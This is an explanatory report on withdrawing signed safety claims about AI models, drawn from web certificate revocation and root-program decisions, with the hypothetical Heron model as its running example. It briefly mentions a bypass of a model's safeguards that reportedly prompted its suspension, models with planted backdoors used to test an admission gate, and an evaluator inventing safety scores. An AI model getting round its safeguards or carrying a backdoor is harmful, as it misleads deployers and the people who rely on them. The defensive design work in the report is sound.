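Merging two safe models by averaging their weights may not produce a safe model, because the average can behave differently from both parents. For example, a model with two weights, *a* and *b*, might output *abx* for an input *x*. If one parent has *a* = *b* = 1 and the other has *a* = *b* = −1, both output *x*. Their average has *a* = *b* = 0 and outputs 0 for every input. Real merges usually combine fine-tunes of the same base, whose weights are much closer together, so such a complete failure is unlikely. Still, matching scores for the parents can't replace a test of the merged model.

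A distilled model's weights may differ in shape from its teacher's, in which case there is no Δ to measure. Whether the distilled model learns to refuse depends largely on which of the teacher's answers its developer collected. If the developer asked Heron only about insurance, the training data may contain no refusals.

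## Withdrawing a claim about one model

Suppose Larkfield discovers that the software judging its safety test was faulty, and that Heron answered 40 of the 500 dangerous prompts. Larkfield's signed claim of a perfect score is false, and other companies are relying on it, so Larkfield needs to withdraw the claim. If a thief copied Larkfield's private key, Larkfield would have to withdraw the key. If Heron turned out to be too dangerous to use, Larkfield might try to withdraw access to the model. Deployers might also withdraw their trust in Larkfield, but that is their decision and would affect everything Larkfield signs.

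On the web, certificate authorities withdraw a key and a statement in the same way, because a certificate is a statement about a key. In April 2014, many server owners feared that a bug in the OpenSSL software had leaked their private keys, so they switched to new keys and asked their authorities to revoke the old certificates.

If a thief copies Larkfield's key, a transparency log limits the damage. The thief can't backdate an entry, so deployers can keep accepting claims that Larkfield logged before the theft. Sigstore's certificates expire after ten minutes, so Larkfield would have little need to withdraw a key. It would only have to recover its account and disown whatever the thief had signed.

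### How browsers check for revoked certificates

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list (CRL), in which an authority signs a list of the serial numbers of certificates it has revoked. The authorities that Firefox accepts publish about 3,000 of these lists. Mozilla's *CRLite* puts their total size at 300 megabytes, and a browser would have to keep downloading them to stay up to date.

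The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) replaced the download with a query about a single certificate. The browser sends the query to the authority while a page loads and receives a signed answer, which is usually valid for a few days. These checks were slow, with a median of about 300 milliseconds per successful check and a mean of nearly a second, according to ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a blog post by the Chrome engineer Adam Langley. The checks also revealed to the authority which website the person at a given internet address was visiting.

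Browser makers then had to decide what to do when no answer came. A browser could reject the certificate, which is called hard-failing, or accept it, which is called soft-failing. Hard-failing would have locked people out of hotel Wi-Fi, where the login page often needs a certificate but the network blocks everything else, including the authority's server. It would also have let attackers take down thousands of websites by overloading one such server. Browsers therefore soft-failed. Langley compared soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because an attacker has to intercept the victim's traffic to use a stolen certificate, and someone who can do that can normally block the status check too.

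With stapling, the website fetches the signed answer and sends it with its certificate, so the visitor no longer waits for the authority or reveals anything to it. But an attacker with a revoked certificate can leave the answer out, or attach one from before the revocation until that answer expires. Leaving it out fails if the certificate carries a marker called Must-Staple, which instructs browsers to reject the certificate when no answer comes with it. Few website owners used the marker; Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP* mentions "a very small percentage" of its subscribers.

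Browser makers also began sending users lists of revoked certificates. An attacker then has to block the updates continuously from the moment of revocation, not just during the attack. Chrome's list, CRLSets, was small enough to send daily because Google included only the important revocations. By Mozilla's count, it includes about 35,000 of four million. Selecting the important ones is difficult because certificate authorities give no reason for about half of all revocations.

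Firefox's CRLite compresses every revocation of a publicly logged certificate into a download that averages 300 kilobytes a day. The browser checks its own copy, so the check doesn't reveal which sites the user visits. Mozilla turned it on for all desktop users in Firefox 137. For those users, it solves most of the problems that made earlier checks useless, but it can only report a certificate that an authority has revoked.

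### Letting certificates expire

A certificate that expires soon has less need of a revocation system. Let's Encrypt turned off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 and now publishes only revocation lists. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives the risk to privacy as the main reason. The service also used considerable resources, handling about 340 billion requests a month at its peak. Google's certificate authority planned to follow, but postponed the change to May 2026 because some customers still depended on OCSP (Google Trust Services, *October 2025*, 2025).

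The industry voted to shorten the maximum lifetime of website certificates in steps, which Helme describes in *Shorter certificates are coming*. If a certificate's details become false on a random day of its life and nobody revokes it, browsers will keep accepting it for half its lifetime on average.

| Issued from | Maximum lifetime | Average time left after the details become false |
|---|---|---|
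| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that a certificate describes the facts at one point in time and becomes less reliable as it ages, for example because a domain may change hands. The ballot calls it "untenable" to rely on revocation alone, because several parties have to act before revocation protects anyone, whereas browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably. All four browser makers that voted supported the ballot, as did 25 of the 30 certificate authorities; the other five abstained. The ballot also shortens how long an authority can reuse a check of who controls a domain, eventually to ten days, so that it can't keep renewing a certificate based on a year-old check.

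### HARICA's two mass revocations

HARICA, a Greek certificate authority that serves universities across Europe, had to revoke most of its recent website certificates twice in July 2026, even though nothing about them was insecure.

Chrome had planned to ban a certain field in website certificates starting 15 June 2026, and HARICA copied that deadline into its own policy document. Chrome later moved the date to March 2027. HARICA updated its engineers' schedule but not the document, so for a month it issued certificates that complied with Chrome's rules but violated its own policy. HARICA's *Issuance of Server TLS Certificates with id-kp-clientAuth KeyPurposeID against CP/CPS* (2026) reports 66,105 such certificates.

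Industry rules give a certificate authority five days to revoke a certificate that breaches the authority's own policy. The CA/Browser Forum's *Revocation Timelines* (2024) calls these rules "absolute". An outsider reported the mismatch on 15 July. HARICA spent most of the five days replacing certificates, then revoked 63,525 of them in 17 minutes, about two hours before the deadline.

By then, Chrome's staff had read the same part of the policy and found another mismatch. In the policy, HARICA still promised to include an OCSP address in every website certificate, but it had stopped doing so in March as the industry abandoned OCSP. This time HARICA had to revoke about 235,000 certificates by 25 July, including the replacements that customers had installed the week before. CESNET, the Czech academic network, warned administrators in *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026) that they would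 have to renew the same certificates again.

Two days before the deadline, 71.36% of the affected domain names had new certificates. HARICA (2026) told its customers that many of them had replaced certificates by hand, although it had asked them to leave this to its software. It said the extra traffic had slowed its systems just as the automatic replacement began. Some customers received duplicates, and about 1,500 certificates could not be replaced automatically. According to HM's *Revocation of certificates by HARICA* (2026), a university in Munich switched to Let's Encrypt while HARICA's portal was slow, and warned that the revocations might take some time to show up in browsers.

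Chrome's team considered both incidents entirely avoidable, because software could have compared HARICA's certificates with its policy, and HARICA agreed. The team said the lesson was not that the rule is too rigid. But participants in a 2025 Mozilla discussion had complained that a trivial error in a document can force an authority to replace every certificate with a nearly identical one. *Results of 2025 Roundtable Discussion* (Wilson, 2025) reports their concern about a "perverse incentive" to write vague policies that nobody can breach. Chrome's team explained how to avoid such revocations but did not say whom they protect.

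Model developers would face the same incentive. If Larkfield had to withdraw its claims whenever its training departed from a detailed public procedure, it would publish a vaguer procedure, and deployers would learn less. A withdrawal notice should therefore give a reason, so that a deployer can treat a false safety score differently from a wrong date in a document. In March 2026 Wilson proposed this kind of division for certificates, separating stolen keys and misissuances from routine replacements.

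Large revocations can go smoothly if the certificate authority has prepared. SSL.com handled 1.7 million certificates within 24 hours in April 2026, and Wayne (2026), in *EJBCA*, considered this a success for SSL.com's mass-revocation plan. Mozilla requires authorities to rehearse. In its yearly drill, Let's Encrypt revokes certificates on a test system and signals customers' software to renew them immediately (Let's Encrypt, 2026).

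### The Alegeus court order

In July 2024 DigiCert found that it had left out an underscore in one of its checks of domain control. The omission affected 83,267 certificates, and the rules gave DigiCert 24 hours to revoke them. It notified customers on the evening of 29 July. The next day one of them, Alegeus Technologies, obtained a temporary restraining order against the revocation from a US court. Less than an hour after the order, DigiCert decided to give every customer up to five days, and it revoked the last certificates on 3 August.

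The order protected one customer with 72 certificates, and it isn't clear how much it contributed to the delay. Rowley (2024), in *Delayed revocation of 1910322*, blames the delay mainly on the short deadline and the lack of automation. DigiCert had also been hearing about risks to critical infrastructure. Many customers hadn't seen the notice within 24 hours, and some mistook the email for phishing.

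The CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025) sets out the arguments for and against delaying revocation. Alegeus said that millions of people could lose access to their healthcare accounts, that DigiCert had made the mistake, and that a week's delay would do little harm. Against this, the industry's rules require customers to accept that a certificate authority may revoke a certificate immediately. The court also hadn't seen all the contract documents, and nobody had explained to it how the public benefits from prompt revocation.

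In June 2025 Matt Palmer asked Mozilla's mailing list how to prevent a repeat. He suggested either making the deadline so short that no customer could get to court in time, or removing from browsers, with no exceptions, any authority that missed it. Under the second rule, an authority would have to either disobey a judge or lose its business. Roman Fischer replied that it would be unethical to force people to ignore the law. Pierre (2025), in *Mitigations needed for legal action imposing delayed revocation*, countered that authorities work under many countries' laws, some of which could require them to weaken security. Both objections are serious, and automatic removal would also harm the millions of people who use an authority's other certificates.

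A gentler idea came up in Mozilla's discussion of late revocations, *Proposal for an Interim Policy to Address Delayed Revocation* (2024). If a domain had needed a delayed revocation, certificate authorities would have to limit the lifetime of its certificates to, for example, 90 days. Owners who couldn't replace a certificate quickly would then have to practise doing so.

A hospital that needs a valid safety claim to keep its software running might sue Larkfield in the same way. Such a case would be harder to win if claims expired, because a judge can order a company to leave an old claim in place for a week but would probably hesitate to make it sign a new one it believes is false.

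### Switching off a model

Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that a developer that hosts its own model can withdraw the model as well as the claim.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, it disabled both models for everyone. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Willison, a software developer, was also running a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute. Its last successful call was just before 9:58 p.m. The next call returned an error message that recommended another model, Opus 4.8, and linked to Anthropic's statement.

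Every program that called the model therefore stopped working at nearly the same time, and this required no lineage record or customer list. Companies that resold access had to tell their own users. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order* quotes the web platform Vercel as saying it didn't know "if or when access to the model will be restored".

Customers learned little about safety from the shutdown, though. A way around Fable 5's safeguards reportedly triggered it, and Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was. Customers could not tell from this whether any particular test result was false. A deployer that had recorded Fable 5's scores in its safety file would have lost the model without learning whether to correct the file.

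Holding a model back before release is much less disruptive, because nobody depends on it yet. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026).

If Larkfield has released Heron's weights, it can't delete the copies on other people's machines, so it can withdraw only its claim about the model. It can't remove that claim from a transparency log and has to add a new entry that cancels it. A deployer who checks only an inclusion proof can miss the cancellation, because the proof shows that the claim is in the log, not whether Larkfield has since cancelled it. The deployer's software also needs a list of cancelled claims, or a recent signed statement that this one still stands.

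A plain list of withdrawn claims, the web's oldest revocation method, might work well for models. A list of 100,000 claims, each identified by a 32-byte digest, would take up 3.2 megabytes. Firefox downloads a 4-megabyte snapshot of revoked certificates every 45 days. A deployer loads a model far less often than a browser opens a page, so it could wait for a fresh copy of the list and refuse to start the model without one.

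Even a check that soft-fails would help somewhat. Langley's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (ImperialViolet, 2014) makes an exception for signed programs and documents, because someone who emails a victim a malicious file usually can't block the victim's status checks. Someone who uploads a bad model to a hub usually can't block them either.

### Three fine-tuners and ten deployers

Suppose Larkfield signed its claim about Heron on 1 March and discovers on 10 April that the judge was faulty. Three companies have fine-tuned Heron, and ten deployers use the fine-tuned models.

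- The insurance software firm never tested its own model and quotes Heron's score instead. Five deployers use this model, including the insurer that runs a volunteer's compressed copy.
- A legal research firm tested its model, but with Larkfield's prompts and the same faulty judge. It has three deployers.
- A hospital software firm tested its model with different prompts and a judge that works. It has two deployers.

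The table compares three arrangements. In the first, Larkfield publishes its withdrawal in a list that everyone's software downloads daily, and signed records connect every model to Heron. The second has no list, but all claims expire after 90 days. The third has a list but no record of which models came from Heron.

| | List with lineage records | Claims that expire after 90 days | List without lineage records |
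|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance firm and five deployers | All learn within a day | Heron's score lapses on 30 May, and nobody learns why | The firm can learn within a day; its deployers depend on being told |
| Legal firm and three deployers | All learn within a day that Heron's score was wrong, and that their own is too if the notice identifies the judge | The firm may renew its false claim | The firm can learn within a day; its deployers depend on being told |
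| Hospital firm and two deployers | All receive a warning, but their own claim stands | The firm has to renew a sound claim | The firm can learn within a day; its deployers may never hear, with little harm |

With the list, Larkfield doesn't need to know who its users are. The insurer's software follows the volunteer's record to the insurance firm's model, and that firm's record to Heron. It then finds Heron's digest on the list and raises an alert. The notice has to identify the judge as well as the model, because the legal firm's mistake did not come from Heron's weights. If a company unconnected to Heron had used the same judge, its results would be suspect too, and no lineage record would show it.

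Expiry works without anyone being notified, but it can be slow. Larkfield's claim lapses 50 days after the discovery. The delay could be longer if the insurance firm signed its own claim on 29 May, relying on Heron's score, and gave it the full 90 days. Deployers could then accept that claim until 27 August, 139 days after Larkfield found the fault. To prevent this, a claim should expire no later than any claim it relies on. Browsers enforce a similar rule when they reject a path that includes an expired certificate.

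Renewal has a bigger weakness in the legal firm's case because Heron's weights don't change. If the firm repeats the same test with the same faulty judge, it will probably get the same false result and sign it again. A certificate authority renewing a certificate eventually has to check the domain again, and that check can reveal a new owner. Renewal helps with Heron only if the firm has to use the current version of the test, including any corrections.

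Without lineage records, the fine-tuners can still compare the list with the Heron files they downloaded. The deployers' files have different digests, so their software finds no match. The insurance firm can warn the customers it knows, but the volunteer doesn't know who downloaded the compressed copy. The insurer would have to revisit the volunteer's page at the right time, or read about Heron in the news and remember where its model came from. Direct contact isn't reliable either, as DigiCert found when customers mistook its email for phishing.

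### Whether expiring claims burden small fine-tuners

A small fine-tuner could reasonably object to having to keep testing a model that hasn't changed. At the prices Schnabl and colleagues reported, though, the computing for four runs a year of Heron's 500-prompt test would cost only about 50 cents on an ordinary GPU or $23 in their enclave.

People's time costs more. Someone has to check answers that the judge may have misread, keep the old software working and sign the new claim. A fine-tuner with 200 models would need 800 runs a year. Automation helps, but one participant in Mozilla's discussion described spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on it and still struggling with the last 0.4%. An outside audit every 90 days would cost far more than most small companies could afford. If only large developers could afford valid claims, deployers might avoid everyone else's models.

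The objection is much stronger against repeating the test on a fixed schedule than against requiring a recent confirmation of the old result. Langley suggested a similar compromise for certificates, which could last for years if browsers required a recent status response with them. An evaluator could test a model once, sign a long-lived result, and then sign a short statement every week that it knows of no reason to withdraw that result. One statement could cover thousands of models. The fine-tuner would have to repeat the test only if the model changed or someone found a fault in the test.

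The evaluator would need to keep track of reported faults, and it would probably charge for this. A volunteer who signs a claim and then loses interest won't confirm anything, so the claim will lapse even if it is true. The volunteer may lose some users as a result, but a deployer should know that nobody is looking after a model before building a product on it.

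## Withdrawing trust in an issuer

Revocation deals with one false claim. If an evaluator made up Heron's score, or keeps making the same mistake, deployers also have to decide whether to believe anything else it has signed. On the web, root programs make this decision about certificate authorities (CAs), and have publicly explained several of their decisions.

### How a root program decides

Chrome keeps a certificate authority (CA) on its list of trusted CAs only while the CA's value to users exceeds the risk it poses. Under Google's policy, a CA shows its value mainly by issuing certificates that working websites install and Chrome relies on to secure connections.

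This test is harder for small CAs to pass. A break-in at a CA with 500 customers could endanger as many people as one at a CA with five million, but the small CA provides much less benefit. In its instructions for applicants, Google warns that it may refuse or remove CAs that don't provide a broad service to browser users.

Evidence about risk comes from audits and incident reports. Each CA needs a full audit at least once a year, with no gap between audit periods. It must also publicly report every breach of the policy, however harmless it looks, and file a second report if it misses a deadline for fixing the breach. Anyone who buys a CA can't assume that Chrome will continue to trust it.

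Chrome Root Program's *CA/Browser Forum F2F 62* (2024), a set of slides for a meeting with the authorities, lists four factors that matter most in judging an incident:

- whether the CA understands the root causes;
- whether it has committed to a convincing fix, with a timeline;
- how it handled earlier incidents and whether it kept its promises;
- how severely the incident affected security.

Only the last factor concerns the harm done. A CA that keeps making harmless mistakes and breaking its promises to fix them can therefore lose its trusted status without ever endangering a user.

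Under Mozilla's *Root Inclusion Considerations*, Mozilla should remove a CA's roots, or stop accepting its new certificates, if the CA appears to have lied about a problem or deliberately broken the rules. The same applies if the CA repeats a misissuance it claimed to have fixed, or if Mozilla reasonably suspects it of close ties to a company that distributes spyware. Weaker signs, such as a mail-drop address or an inexperienced auditor, count only in combination.

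An ordinary audit report is of limited help with these questions because it gives the auditor's conclusion but little about how the auditor reached it. Participants on Mozilla's mailing list had this difficulty with DigiNotar's audits. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* announces a new policy, version 3.1, that addresses it. Since 1 July 2026, a CA's public description of its practices has had to be detailed enough for a competent reviewer to tell what the CA has promised and how it keeps its word. That should make it harder for CAs to protect themselves with policies too vague to breach.

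For audit periods starting on or after 1 July 2027, CAs that serve websites will also need a Detailed Controls Report. The report must describe the systems the auditor examined, the CA's safeguards, how the auditor tested them, the results and any weaknesses. Mozilla expects to read these reports only when it has a reason to, such as after an incident. An AI evaluator could produce a similar report showing how it chose its prompts, how many answers its staff checked by hand and how often the AI judge was wrong.

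### WoSign and StartCom

On 17 August 2016, GitHub's security team told Google that the Chinese certificate authority WoSign had issued a certificate for one of GitHub's domains without permission. Google, Mozilla and outside researchers investigated publicly and found other misissued certificates.

They also found that WoSign had been deceptive. Authorities had agreed to stop issuing certificates that used SHA-1, an ageing hash function, by 1 January 2016, but WoSign kept issuing them after the deadline and backdated them. It had also bought another authority, StartCom, and had not told Mozilla, although the rules required it to. Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) reports that representatives of the two companies denied both allegations until there was enough evidence to prove them.

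Mozilla decided that Firefox would reject WoSign and StartCom certificates dated after 21 October 2016. Mozilla also stopped accepting audits by Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office. The two companies could apply again with new roots.

Google chose the same date but was stricter about older certificates. Chrome would temporarily accept them only if they met its rules on public logging or belonged to a limited set of domains known to be customers (Whalley, 2016, *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*). Later versions would narrow and then end these exceptions.

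### Symantec

Symantec sold certificates under brands including VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust. In January 2017, a post on Mozilla's mailing list drew attention to some questionable ones. According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), the investigation found that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known for some time that their security was poor. Google had dealt with a separate Symantec incident in 2015 and saw the two as part of a continuing pattern.

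An overnight ban would have broken a great many websites, so Google set a timetable of more than a year. Symantec arranged to sell the business to DigiCert, which would issue new certificates from its own systems. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* records how Chrome then dropped the old ones:

| Version of Chrome | Certificates from Symantec's old systems that it stopped accepting |
|---|---|
| 65 | Those issued after 1 December 2017 |
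| 66, planned for April 2018 | Those issued before 1 June 2016, which Chromium considered most at risk |
| 70, planned for October 2018 | Nearly all the rest |

The few exceptions were certificates from CAs beneath Symantec's roots that other organisations ran and had audited independently. Everyone else had to replace their certificates, but most had many months to do it.

### Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock

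At the meeting on 28 May 2024, Chrome's staff told authorities that recent trends in incident reports were unacceptable, citing, among other examples, that late revocations had become routine. The slides named no company. A month later, Google announced that it would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust.

Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) describes six years of compliance failures by Entrust, along with broken commitments to improve and no measurable progress. It does not allege a break-in or a forged certificate. Chrome would reject certificates that Entrust issued after 11 November 2024, a date Google had moved to match a browser release.

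On 30 May 2025, Google announced the same remedy for Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, with a cut-off of 31 July. Google cited "patterns of concerning behavior observed over the past year" and a loss of integrity. It gave its reasons in almost the same words it had used for Entrust, so other authorities would have to read the two companies' incident reports to learn which failures mattered most.

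Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* gives a practitioner's reading of the phrase. A certificate authority that fits it typically blames an incident on something superficial, such as a bug or a missed review, without asking why that happened. It then repeats the mistake or fails to make the changes it promised. It may also argue that breaking a rule doesn't matter if security was unaffected, although the rules make no such exception.

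### Immediate removal and distrust after a date

If a browser removes a CA immediately, it rejects all of the CA's certificates, including the sound ones. Visitors to the affected websites see a full-page warning until the owners install replacements. If the browser sets a cut-off date instead, it keeps accepting certificates issued before that date until they expire, so owners can switch to another CA at their next renewal. A website with an Entrust certificate issued on the last permitted day in November 2024 could have kept using it until mid-December 2025. Google removes a CA's root once none of the certificates from before the cut-off are still valid.

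A cut-off works only if the browser can tell when the CA issued a certificate. Each certificate contains a start date, but the CA writes that date itself, and WoSign had already falsified some. Mozilla nevertheless based the cut-off on WoSign's dates. As a safeguard, it threatened to remove the roots immediately and permanently if anyone discovered more backdating. Ristic (2017) points out that nobody could verify a certificate's dates without a widely used public log. He adds that browser makers couldn't reliably exempt all the older certificates, and many websites had problems.

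Chrome now uses log timestamps instead. For Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) exempts a certificate if its earliest log timestamp is no later than 31 July 2025. A CA would need a log operator's help to backdate a certificate. One dishonest operator might be enough, because only the earliest timestamp has to meet the cut-off. But a monitor that had copied the log a few days after the false date could show that the entry was missing.

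In October 2026, browser makers applied both remedies to the Indian authority eMudhra. A researcher reported that eMudhra had generated the keys of eight intermediate CAs with almost no randomness. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) warns that anyone could therefore forge certificates for any website. Jackson, in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, reports that Mozilla blocked the eight intermediates in Firefox within three hours of hearing about them. Google blocked them in Chrome and then removed the root above them.

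A cut-off would not have been enough for these keys. According to *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates From Indian Firm eMudhra?* (Kanchwala, 2026), eMudhra blamed a flawed April 2025 key ceremony, the procedure for generating a CA's keys. An attacker might have used the keys at any time in the following 18 months. A log timestamp from 2025 would show that a certificate existed then, but not that eMudhra had made it.

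Removing the root immediately was disruptive, though. EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026) gives eMudhra's initial estimate that about 30,000 certificates needed replacing. Mozilla also removed the root from the list that other software makers copy, and Jackson acknowledged that some of those makers' users would temporarily be unable to reach certain servers.

Nobody had shown that the keys under eMudhra's other root in Chrome were weak. But when Google and others asked how the company generated and managed its keys, its answers did not convincingly rule out a wider problem, according to the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*. Google decided that Chrome would reject certificates under this root if their earliest log timestamp was after 16 November 2026, and continue to accept older ones. eMudhra had already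 announced that it was leaving the business.

### Which remedy fits an evaluator

Suppose an evaluator has signed safety scores for 300 models, and deployers learn that some of its work is bad. They need to know when the problem began and whether the evaluator was careless or dishonest.

| Finding | What deployers should do with earlier claims |
|---|---|
| Staff stopped checking the AI judge's answers in March | Keep those that a public log shows were signed before March |
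| The evaluator invented scores for some models | Reject them all until someone repeats the tests |
| A thief copied the signing key on a known date | Keep those logged before that date |
| A thief copied the key, but nobody knows when | Reject them all unless the evaluator can confirm each one from records the thief couldn't alter |

Deployers can use a log to check when the evaluator signed a claim, but not when the evaluator became careless. The evaluator may be the only source for that date, and it has an incentive to give a late one. So deployers should treat an unexplained date much as Google treated eMudhra's answers, and require records that the evaluator could not have changed.

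Invented scores are worse because an evaluator that made up one result may well have made up earlier ones. Deployers who have found only one invented score therefore have good reason to doubt the evaluator's earlier scores too. Those scores could still be accurate, since an evaluator that invents a good score for a safe model may happen to be right.

A second evaluator could repeat the tests for 30 models chosen at random from the 300. If it confirmed every score, deployers could be 95% confident that no more than about 10% of all the scores were wrong. That might be enough to justify giving developers time to arrange new tests, but probably not for a model that advises doctors.

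Safety scores take longer to replace than website certificates. Let's Encrypt often issues a free replacement certificate within minutes, but a developer whose score is rejected has to find another evaluator, give it access to the model and wait for the results. This is an argument for withdrawing trust in phases, as happened with Symantec. Deployers could reject the most doubtful scores immediately and set a deadline for replacing the others.

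Deployers could also distrust an issuer for only one kind of claim. Mozilla and Microsoft already list the purposes for which they accept each root, such as websites or email. If Larkfield had invented a safety score, deployers should stop believing its other scores, but they could still use its signed digests to check that they had downloaded the right files. If someone had stolen Larkfield's key, deployers would have to question the digests too.

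### The reach of a browser maker

The strongest objection to copying this system is that a few browser makers can enforce a decision for nearly everyone on the web, and nobody has that power over AI models.

*Certificate Root Stores* (Purushothaman, Thompson and Abdou, 2022) compared the lists of root certificates that the major software makers trust. Microsoft's had 432, Apple's had 159 and Mozilla's had 158, with only 123 on all three. The lists differ much less in practice. Of roughly 585,000 trusted certificates in an internet-wide database, only 26 were acceptable to Microsoft alone, one to Apple alone and none to Mozilla alone. Website owners overwhelmingly use certificate authorities (CAs) that all the major software makers accept, because they can't choose their visitors' browsers. If one major browser drops a CA, that CA's certificates are of little use to a public website.

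Browser makers can also act quickly and broadly. On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome would stop accepting ECDSA P-256 CA keys, a widely used type, on 15 March 2027. The decision applies to a type of key rather than a particular authority, but every affected website has a little over three months to get a new certificate.

A deployer usually chooses both the model and the software that checks the claims made about it. If the software blocks a model because the model's evaluator is no longer trusted, the deployer can turn the check off. The nearest equivalent on the web is a company that manages its employees' computers. It can install a root certificate that Chrome no longer accepts by default, and Chrome will then trust that certificate on those machines.

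### Who could keep a list for models

**Model hubs** could stop displaying a distrusted evaluator's scores, or make their download tools refuse models that depend on those scores. This would reach many small deployers, who tend to use the default settings. But anyone could still get the files from another site, and a hub has no control over models that developers host themselves. Hubs may also hesitate to act against evaluators that popular developers use, because they don't want to upset those developers.

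**Cloud marketplaces** have more control. Amazon, Google and Microsoft let customers run other developers' models on their cloud servers, and they could refuse to start a model that lacks an acceptable safety claim. A customer couldn't simply switch off that check. However, all three also develop their own models and have invested in other developers, so each would be deciding whether to trust evaluators that test its own products and its competitors'.

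**Public buyers**, such as a health service or a defence ministry, could specify in their contracts which evaluators they accept. A developer that needs such a contract would probably use the same evaluation for its other customers. Of the four candidates, public buyers have the interests most like those of a browser's users, since they suffer if a model they bought is unsafe. But they can't set terms for private deployers, and a hospital that depends on a model may be reluctant to reject the evaluator that assessed it.

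**Regulators** could bind every deployer in their country. They would usually have to give reasons and defend them in court, which protects evaluators from arbitrary treatment but takes time. DigiNotar's bankruptcy trustee was still contesting the Dutch regulator's decision two years after the break-in, whereas Mozilla blocked eMudhra's weak keys the same evening. To act quickly, a regulator would need the power to suspend an evaluator before holding a hearing. It might also be lenient with evaluators that help its own country's AI companies.

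No single candidate could do what a browser maker does. Together, public buyers and marketplaces might come close if the buyers set the criteria and the marketplaces enforced them. Even then, the arrangement would not cover companies that run downloaded models on their own machines.

A nonprofit could also maintain a list of trusted evaluators for others to copy, as Mozilla does for certificate authorities. Ubuntu and Android base their root lists largely on Mozilla's, so they don't have to investigate every authority themselves. A shared list of evaluators would help small hubs and deployers that can't afford such investigations, but they would also copy the nonprofit's mistakes.

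### Concentrated power and small developers

Whoever kept a widely used list could decide which evaluators stayed in business. Root programs already have this power over certificate authorities, and Mozilla does not have to explain why it accepts or refuses a root.

Politics also affects the lists. Purushothaman and colleagues counted 61 government-issued roots on Microsoft's list, compared with 11 on Apple's and nine on Mozilla's. Mozilla may refuse or remove an authority that cannot sign a contract with a US-based company. A similar rule for AI evaluators could exclude some for reasons unrelated to the quality of their tests. If it excluded Chinese evaluators, for example, deployers would lose assessments from people who may know Chinese models best.

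Such a list would be less dangerous if its keeper published the criteria and the evidence for each removal and let the evaluator reply in public. Deployers could also be free to add or remove evaluators on their own systems, as companies can with Chrome's roots. This would weaken enforcement but limit the harm if the keeper makes a bad decision.

The list needn't favour large evaluators as strongly as Chrome's test favours large CAs, because a small evaluator endangers only those who rely on the models it has tested. The keeper could also accept an evaluator for a narrow subject, such as medical advice in Hungarian. Microsoft similarly lets government authorities that haven't passed the standard audits join its list if they agree to issue website certificates only for their own government's domains.

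Small developers face a different problem, because they may be unable to pay any evaluator on the list. If marketplaces refused every model without a listed evaluator's score, they could exclude a volunteer's model even if it was safe. A hub could run a standard test on small developers' models for free. It could also label a model as untested and let deployers decide whether to use it. A hospital could then refuse untested models, while a student could still download one.

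## What a fine-tuner or deployer can rely on

Before the insurer offers a model to its customers, it has to decide which claims about the model to check and which to rely on, meaning act on without repeating the work behind them. When the insurer hashes its copy of Heron and compares the result with Larkfield's signed digest, it relies on Larkfield only to have signed the correct digest. If it accepts the score from Larkfield's 500-prompt test, it relies on Larkfield for the prompts, the test run and the judging.

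A company has technical grounds for relying on a claim if its checks would probably catch a false one. It has contractual grounds if somebody has promised to compensate it when the claim is false. It has legal grounds if the law protects companies that act on such claims. A company can have one kind of grounds without another. For example, it can be nearly certain of a free model's digest even though nobody would compensate it if the digest were wrong.

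### An admission gate for models

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose an admission gate, a checkpoint that a model has to pass before a company fine-tunes it or puts it into service. The model arrives with signed claims about its training, such as the data, code and settings, and about its release, such as the file format and the results of malware scans. The gate then works through up to four steps:

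1. It checks the file format and rejects formats that can run hidden code when the model loads.
2. It verifies any signatures and provenance records.
3. It scans the files and the software packages that come with them.
4. If the company has tools that watch a model while it runs, the gate can also use their reports.

The gate allows the model, blocks it, or quarantines it until a person has looked into the problem. It also records every decision for later audits.

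In the paper's example, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public hub in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines the model and lists ways the team could get it released, such as converting it to a safer format. If the model tries to contact an outside server when the company loads it in isolation, the gate may block the model. Models that pass still run with restricted access to files and the network, which limits the damage if the gate missed something.

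The paper offers a design and an evaluation plan but no results. Tan and colleagues plan to try the gate on a compromised software package, malicious files collected from Hugging Face and models with planted backdoors. They would measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's rules. A gate that quarantined everything could score 100%, so their planned count of false alarms on harmless models matters just as much.

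The design is better suited to detecting dangerous files than dangerous behaviour. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that scanning can't fully detect subtle backdoors, and they ask only for results from minimal checks that the model works. A deployer would have to write its own rules for safety scores.

### One decision from start to finish

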